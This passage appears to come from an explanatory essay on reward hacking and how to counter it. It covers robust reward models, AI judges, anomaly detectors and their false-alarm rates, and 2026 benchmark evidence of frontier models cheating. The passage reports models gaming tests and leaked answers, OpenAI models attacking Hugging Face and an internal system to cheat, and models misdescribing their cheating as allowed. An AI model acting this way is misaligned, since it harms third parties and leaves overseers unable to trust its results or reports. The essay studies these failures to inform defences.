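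The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, marked as worse than ordinary ones, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this process, the attack no longer worked. Language models could train against the hardened reward models for three times as many steps without reward hacking. Although the process defeated only one kind of attack, this is the best direct evidence for Hendrycks's remedy, because the hardened models withstood more of the same kind of optimization.

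Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether protection against one attack carries over to others. They attacked reward models and search-ranking models with typos, word swaps and irrelevant inserted sentences. Training against a single type of attack often failed to protect a model against the rest. Combining several types worked better, and sometimes protected a model against an attack better than training on that attack alone. Language models trained with the resulting reward models also showed less reward hacking.

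They also found that weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. In their main tests, the search for a successful word swap or typo could run for up to 512 steps. A long training run may search for much longer, and it isn't limited to a list of known attacks.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model err on the low side, since the policy exploits overestimates. It also notes that adversarial training can be unstable when the reward model keeps changing while the policy learns from it. This caution probably helps most with strange answers. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models barely correlated with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05 with the gold score), but the correlation was −0.70 for answers written to fool a reward model. A developer who penalized all disagreement to catch the bad answers would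 therefore add noise to the scores of ordinary ones.

### AI systems as judges of other AI systems

The textbook describes a worst case in which people are too slow or unreliable to supervise advanced AI and leave more of the work to other AI systems. Some of these evaluators would score behaviour during training, while others would screen what deployed systems do or watch for signs that a system had gone rogue. If a system fools the evaluator that trains it, it learns the wrong values, and if it also fools the monitors, people may not find out. Hendrycks is especially worried about AI systems that help build their successors, because one undetected failure could then affect the next generation. He doubts that adding more evaluators would be enough to catch subtle attacks.

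Hendrycks leaves open whether attack or defence will prove easier in the long run, but says that attackers have historically had the advantage. For example, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97 percent of its games. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected a program built to beat opponents to be unusually hard to exploit.

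In early 2023, FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20 percent chance of researchers solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, and a 35 percent chance that they never would. These subjective estimates deserve little weight now, but its analysis of incentives has held up better. A system that learns from an evaluator's scores is under direct pressure to exploit that evaluator. The pressure is much weaker if developers use the evaluator only once, as a final check. Some of it returns if they keep using the evaluator to decide which training runs to abandon, because the surviving runs are the ones that passed. This is a good reason to keep some evaluators out of training altogether.

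### What robustness leaves unrepaired

Robustness cannot correct a badly chosen target, such as watch time or, in the healthcare algorithm, cost. The textbook implies this by describing reliability as largely dependent on adversarial robustness only once models can represent a wider range of human values.

The gold-model experiments have the same limitation. Gao and colleagues point out that they measured the proxy's errors about the gold model, not the gold model's errors about what people want. For example, a perfectly robust model of the evaluators' judgements would still have rewarded the simulated claw for its fake grasp.

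Hendrycks lists several other objections in his forum post, without necessarily agreeing with them. One is that robustness reduces capability too much. This has been a problem for image classifiers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a method with guaranteed protection against only very small changes to an image. It classified 84 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91 percent for the best unprotected system. Reward models may be different, since Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training could also improve their models' performance on ordinary tasks.

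Hendrycks also reports doubts about how well lessons from images transfer to text, since an attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually but has to swap one word for another. This concern was fair when most of the evidence came from images, but researchers have since attacked and hardened text-based reward models directly, so the case for robust proxies no longer depends on applying lessons from images to text.

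The last objection is that two intelligent agents able to reason about each other will necessarily collude, whatever their goals, which would make the evaluator's robustness irrelevant. "Necessarily" is much too strong, since a reward model that only outputs a score has no evident way to benefit from a deal. The worry is more serious if the evaluator is a general-purpose AI system, perhaps a copy of the one it is judging. It might then recognize bad behaviour and approve it anyway, and training it to resist deception would not help.

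### Should an agent aim at a score at all?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2022. Turner imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise him to care about working hard, or to care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. The two versions of the boy behave alike at first. As they get cleverer, the one who cares about her ratings starts looking for ways to make her overrate him, while the other has no reason to.

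Turner thought an AI system that searched for highly rated plans would behave like the boy who cares about ratings. Anyone who picks the highest-rated option from a long list is likely to pick one whose rating is too high, and the problem gets worse as the list gets longer. A powerful planner could consider an enormous number of options. Turner doubted anyone would ever build an evaluator that could withstand such a search, and thought it wasteful to build a system in which one part works to fool another.

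Critics replied that giving an agent values directly can fail in a similar way. A trainer who wants an agent to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and the agent might then pursue pictures with all its ability. They also argued that an evaluator can make errors as long as the particular agent it judges cannot exploit them. Turner answered that an agent with roughly the right values would try to avoid mistakes about them, whereas an agent that wants high ratings would seek mistakes out. That difference is real, but it helps only if the trainer first gets the values roughly right.

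Turner objected to agents that are motivated by ratings, and explicitly left out the use of an evaluator in training. Much of Hendrycks's argument is about training, where a reward model's errors shape the agent whatever goals it ends up with. A developer could therefore accept Turner's advice about an agent's motivations and still need a robust reward model to train it.

### Limiting the optimization instead

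Developers can also leave the proxy as it is and optimize it less. A common method is to penalize the language model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest limiting the KL divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A lower limit would waste some of the data, and a higher one would risk over-optimization.

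Another option is to stop periodically, collect new human judgements and train a fresh reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a reinforcement learning run into k such stages would raise the final gold score by

βd log k.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages. Within those limits, it supports Hendrycks's advice to keep updating a proxy.

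In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI systems. They argue that developers can never specify their intentions perfectly, and that training never produces exactly the system they specified. With enough optimization, they say, the resulting gap will plausibly turn the system against its developers' intentions. Since nobody can tell in advance when this will happen, they conclude that developers should not keep optimizing towards that point. They also argue that capable agents would then resist correction, so the loss of control could be irreversible.

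Gao and colleagues could predict from their fitted formulas where the gold score would peak, but only because they had a gold model to consult. A developer who wants to improve people's lives has no such model, so Maier and colleagues' premise still seems right where it matters most. It also makes their proposal hard to apply, because a developer who cannot locate the breaking point does not know where to set the limit. KL divergence is an imperfect guide, since a small but well-targeted change can alter a system's behaviour substantially. A company that stops optimizing early may also lose business to one that doesn't.

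A limit on optimization sacrifices less when the proxy is robust. In the formula for best-of-n sampling, halving β doubles both the distance at which the true score peaks and the height of the peak. But a developer could mistakenly trust a robustness test that missed something. If the developer wrongly believes β has halved and doubles the distance, the true score falls back to where it started.

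## Can monitoring catch proxy gaming as it happens?

A developer who cannot predict where a proxy will fail can still watch for signs that it is failing. This monitoring is Hendrycks's second remedy, and its main tool is anomaly detection. A detector flags inputs or behaviour that differ from earlier examples. A person then reviews the case, or the system automatically switches to a cautious fallback policy.

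In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues explained how monitoring might work for "human approval" proxies, which reward a system when people approve of its actions. A system can win approval by deceiving people, so most of the proposals target deception. Anomaly detectors would look for false statements and unexpected activity, helping operators decide when to intervene. Honesty research would aim to produce models that assert only what they believe. Other AI systems would check claims that people cannot verify in a reasonable time, especially those that are convincing but false. It is not clear that any of these methods would have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because a model can praise a bad plan without making a false claim.

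Hendrycks and Mazeika fit both remedies into a formula from risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

A chemical company can reduce the risk from leaks by using safer chemicals (less hazard), building its plants far from towns (less exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In AI, robustness lowers vulnerability, while monitoring lowers exposure by shortening the time a system can game its proxy unchecked.

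The multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the formula is not meant for calculation. The formula also makes the two remedies look more separate than they are, because a monitor is often a neural network that must itself be robust. Hendrycks and Mazeika add a version that divides by people's ability to cope with an accident, which may be zero if they lose control of a powerful AI system. Taken literally, that version makes any remaining risk infinite, so it can't be used to distinguish a good monitor from a bad one.

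### The traffic experiment

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made the first systematic study of when reward hacking appears and whether a detector can catch it. They used four simulated environments: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. They defined a true reward for each environment, then trained agents on faulty versions of it, or proxies, nine in all. Four proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, for example by penalizing lane changes too little. Four used different considerations from the true reward, such as average speed in place of commute time. The last measured speed only near the point where cars merge.

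The researchers then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward, but under five of the nine proxies they also earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the drop was sudden.

The textbook's motorway example comes from this experiment. Small networks steered their cars onto the motorway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size held their cars back on the slip road instead, which made the average commute much longer. A designer who had tested only small networks and extrapolated from the results would not have predicted this.

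Two of the five failures are less clear-cut. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see much illness. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. Many patients would prefer the supposedly misaligned treatment. These agents did well at the tasks their proxies measured, so they resemble the healthcare algorithm more than the boat.

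The count of five also leaves out some gaming. It covers only the effect of network size. When the researchers trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a proxy outside the five, its true reward eventually fell as well. Some other Riverraid agents, rewarded for surviving without shooting, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

### Can a detector spot the bad policies?

Because the sudden drops came with little warning, Pan and colleagues set up a detection task. They gave each detector a trusted policy, usually a fairly small network whose behaviour was acceptable but not the best possible. The detector had to separate problematic policies from acceptable ones without seeing the true reward. There were 74 policies across five tasks.

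The baseline detectors measured the distance between the unknown policy's action probabilities and those the trusted policy would have had in the same situations, throughout a run. Two detectors took the average distance, one using Jensen–Shannon distance and the other Hellinger distance, and a third took the range between the largest and smallest distances. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

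| Task | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

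Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and both averaging detectors did little better than chance on the textbook's example. The scores are also imprecise. The COVID-19 task had only six problematic and seven acceptable policies, so each score there is based on 42 comparisons.

A larger problem is that these detectors measure how much a policy differs from a mediocre one, and a better policy also differs. They will therefore flag some improvements along with the gaming. Pan and colleagues suggested that developers could also use a detector during training to remove bad behaviour, but training would then push the agent to fool the detector, as it does with any evaluator used this way.

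### Do more capable systems game more?

The textbook claims that more intelligent AI systems will be better at exploiting proxies. The traffic experiment supports this, although Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between their two sizes of language model. There is now much more evidence, because developers train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where software can score the results. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking during this training.

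The claim holds up well if it is about skill. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a progression from accidental exploits like the boat's to agents that deliberately search for leaked answers and try another route when blocked. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

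The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills and counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs per model. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributed much of the variation to how developers had trained each model.

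Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls it the company's most capable model to date. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, Mythos Preview still cheated 37.5 percent of the time on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6.

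Other comparisons conflict on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites a report by the coding software company Cursor in which they generally did, except for GPT models. A benchmark called ImpossibleBench gave the same result, except for Claude models. But *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests and found smaller gaps for more capable models. This is weaker evidence of less gaming than it seems, because nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and a model that programs poorly can fail hidden tests without gaming anything.

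How often frontier models game their tasks also depends heavily on the tasks chosen, so no single figure can describe it. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and seven agents took them in 57.1 percent of runs on average. A Claude Opus model had the highest rate, at 76.1 percent.

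Task difficulty may explain part of the conflict. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every model tried to obtain answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. A more capable model needs shortcuts less on any given task, but people also give more capable models harder tasks. So the textbook's claim could be right about skill at gaming even if gaming doesn't become more frequent.

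Gaming also makes capability harder to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. A link between gaming and benchmark scores may therefore appear partly because gaming raised the scores.

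### How well do current detectors work?

Detection has improved a good deal since 2022, mainly because language models can now read a record of an agent's actions and judge it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching coding agents that cheat: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model as judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little.

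*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) brought together eleven public datasets related to reward hacking. Six language models judged about 5,000 examples from six of these datasets. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962, or 96.2 percent on the scale used above. But at the same alarm threshold, the models' false alarm rates ranged from 2.2 to 35.3 percent.

The detectors did worse on long runs in which agents used software tools, where they would be most useful. On two datasets of such runs, four of the strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught fell by roughly 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets differ from the others in several ways, so length may not be the cause.

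Training a detector on known examples had mixed results. When the researchers trained a small model on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, its average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. This is a concern because Hendrycks wants detectors to catch "unknown unknowns". These language models recognize behaviour that fits a description of reward hacking, which is different from detecting unusual behaviour.

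Asking the model what it did is even less reliable. AISI found that models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often described it as allowed. Some may have misunderstood the rules. If so, the honesty research that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed would not solve the problem, since a model can sincerely report that it did nothing wrong. A model's written reasoning can also reveal gaming, but it is not always a complete or accurate account of what the model is doing.

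### Why false alarms matter

Quan and colleagues' data contain similar numbers of hacks and clean examples for each kind of behaviour. If gaming is much rarer in ordinary use, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of episodes that are gamed, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean episodes that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

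pr / (pr + f(1 − p)).

In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 episodes is gamed, and a detector catches 95 percent of these with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Out of 100,000 episodes, the detector catches 95 of the 100 gamed ones but also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent, far below the 2.2 percent that Quan and colleagues' best model achieved.

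A detector like this is still useful because it cuts the number of episodes a reviewer would have to read to find a gamed one from about 1,000 to about 12. The danger is alarm fatigue, in which people who see ten false alarms for every real one stop taking alarms seriously. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues asked for detectors that catch most hazards and rarely raise false alarms.

An automatic fallback avoids the problem of human fatigue, but it would interrupt 1 percent of clean episodes. A company could probably accept that in a coding assistant, but it would be harder to accept in a system that controls traffic, where stopping can itself be dangerous.

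### Is detection too late?

One objection to anomaly detection that Hendrycks lists in his forum post is that detecting a rogue system doesn't help if nobody can stop it by then. His answer is to aim for detectors that give plenty of warning, including by catching systems that are already causing harm on a smaller scale. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found make early warning harder, but they appeared between one size of network and the next, so a developer could still test each new network in simulation before using it.

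An early warning helps only if the response is adequate. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash in early July 2026 alerted the company. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to misuse the same system, and the attacks on Hugging Face followed soon after.

Another objection is that detection only protects people from a bad system, when it would be better to prevent the system from being bad. This is true, and it is a reason to combine detection with other measures, as Hendrycks recommends. Detection can also help with prevention, since a developer who finds a loophole can close it before the next training run. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. By the same reasoning,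 a sharp fall in detected cheating could mean either that models had become better behaved or that they had become harder to catch.

Hendrycks also reports the worry that better detectors could help totalitarian governments, and he does not respond to it. A monitor that checks an AI agent's work on a coding test poses little threat to anyone's freedom, but Hendrycks also wants detectors to identify malicious users, which means monitoring people. A government could use the same tools against its critics, and technical research cannot settle who may use them.

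Hendrycks argues that even a superintelligence might not spot every rare disaster or new form of misuse the moment it began, so research could still provide earlier warnings. This is his response to the claim that anomalies will be easy to detect once models are more intelligent.

### What if gaming becomes normal?

Anomaly detection works best when the target behaviour is unusual, and gaming may no longer be unusual. *Coding or Cheating?* interprets the behaviour it found as a shortcut that models learned in training environments that leaked the answers, and kept using when the answers were no longer available. Rogero also cites Cursor's review of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark, in which an AI auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. A detector that learned what was normal from those successes might flag the honest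 solutions instead.

False alarms are less of a problem when gaming is common. If 10 percent of episodes were gamed in the invented example above, about 91 percent of the alarms would be real. But this assumes that the detector still catches 95 percent of the gaming. It may catch less if the behaviour it learned to treat as normal included gaming.

Developers can get around this by choosing the standard of comparison themselves. Pan and colleagues did so with their trusted policies, but a small network that manages a motorway junction acceptably is much easier to find than a trusted model for difficult programming. Quan and colleagues describe gaming to a language model, which does not require gaming to be rare but works less well on unfamiliar kinds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known loopholes into a test environment so that software can record with certainty whether an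 agent uses them. This removes the need for a judge, but it covers only the loopholes that someone thought to plant.
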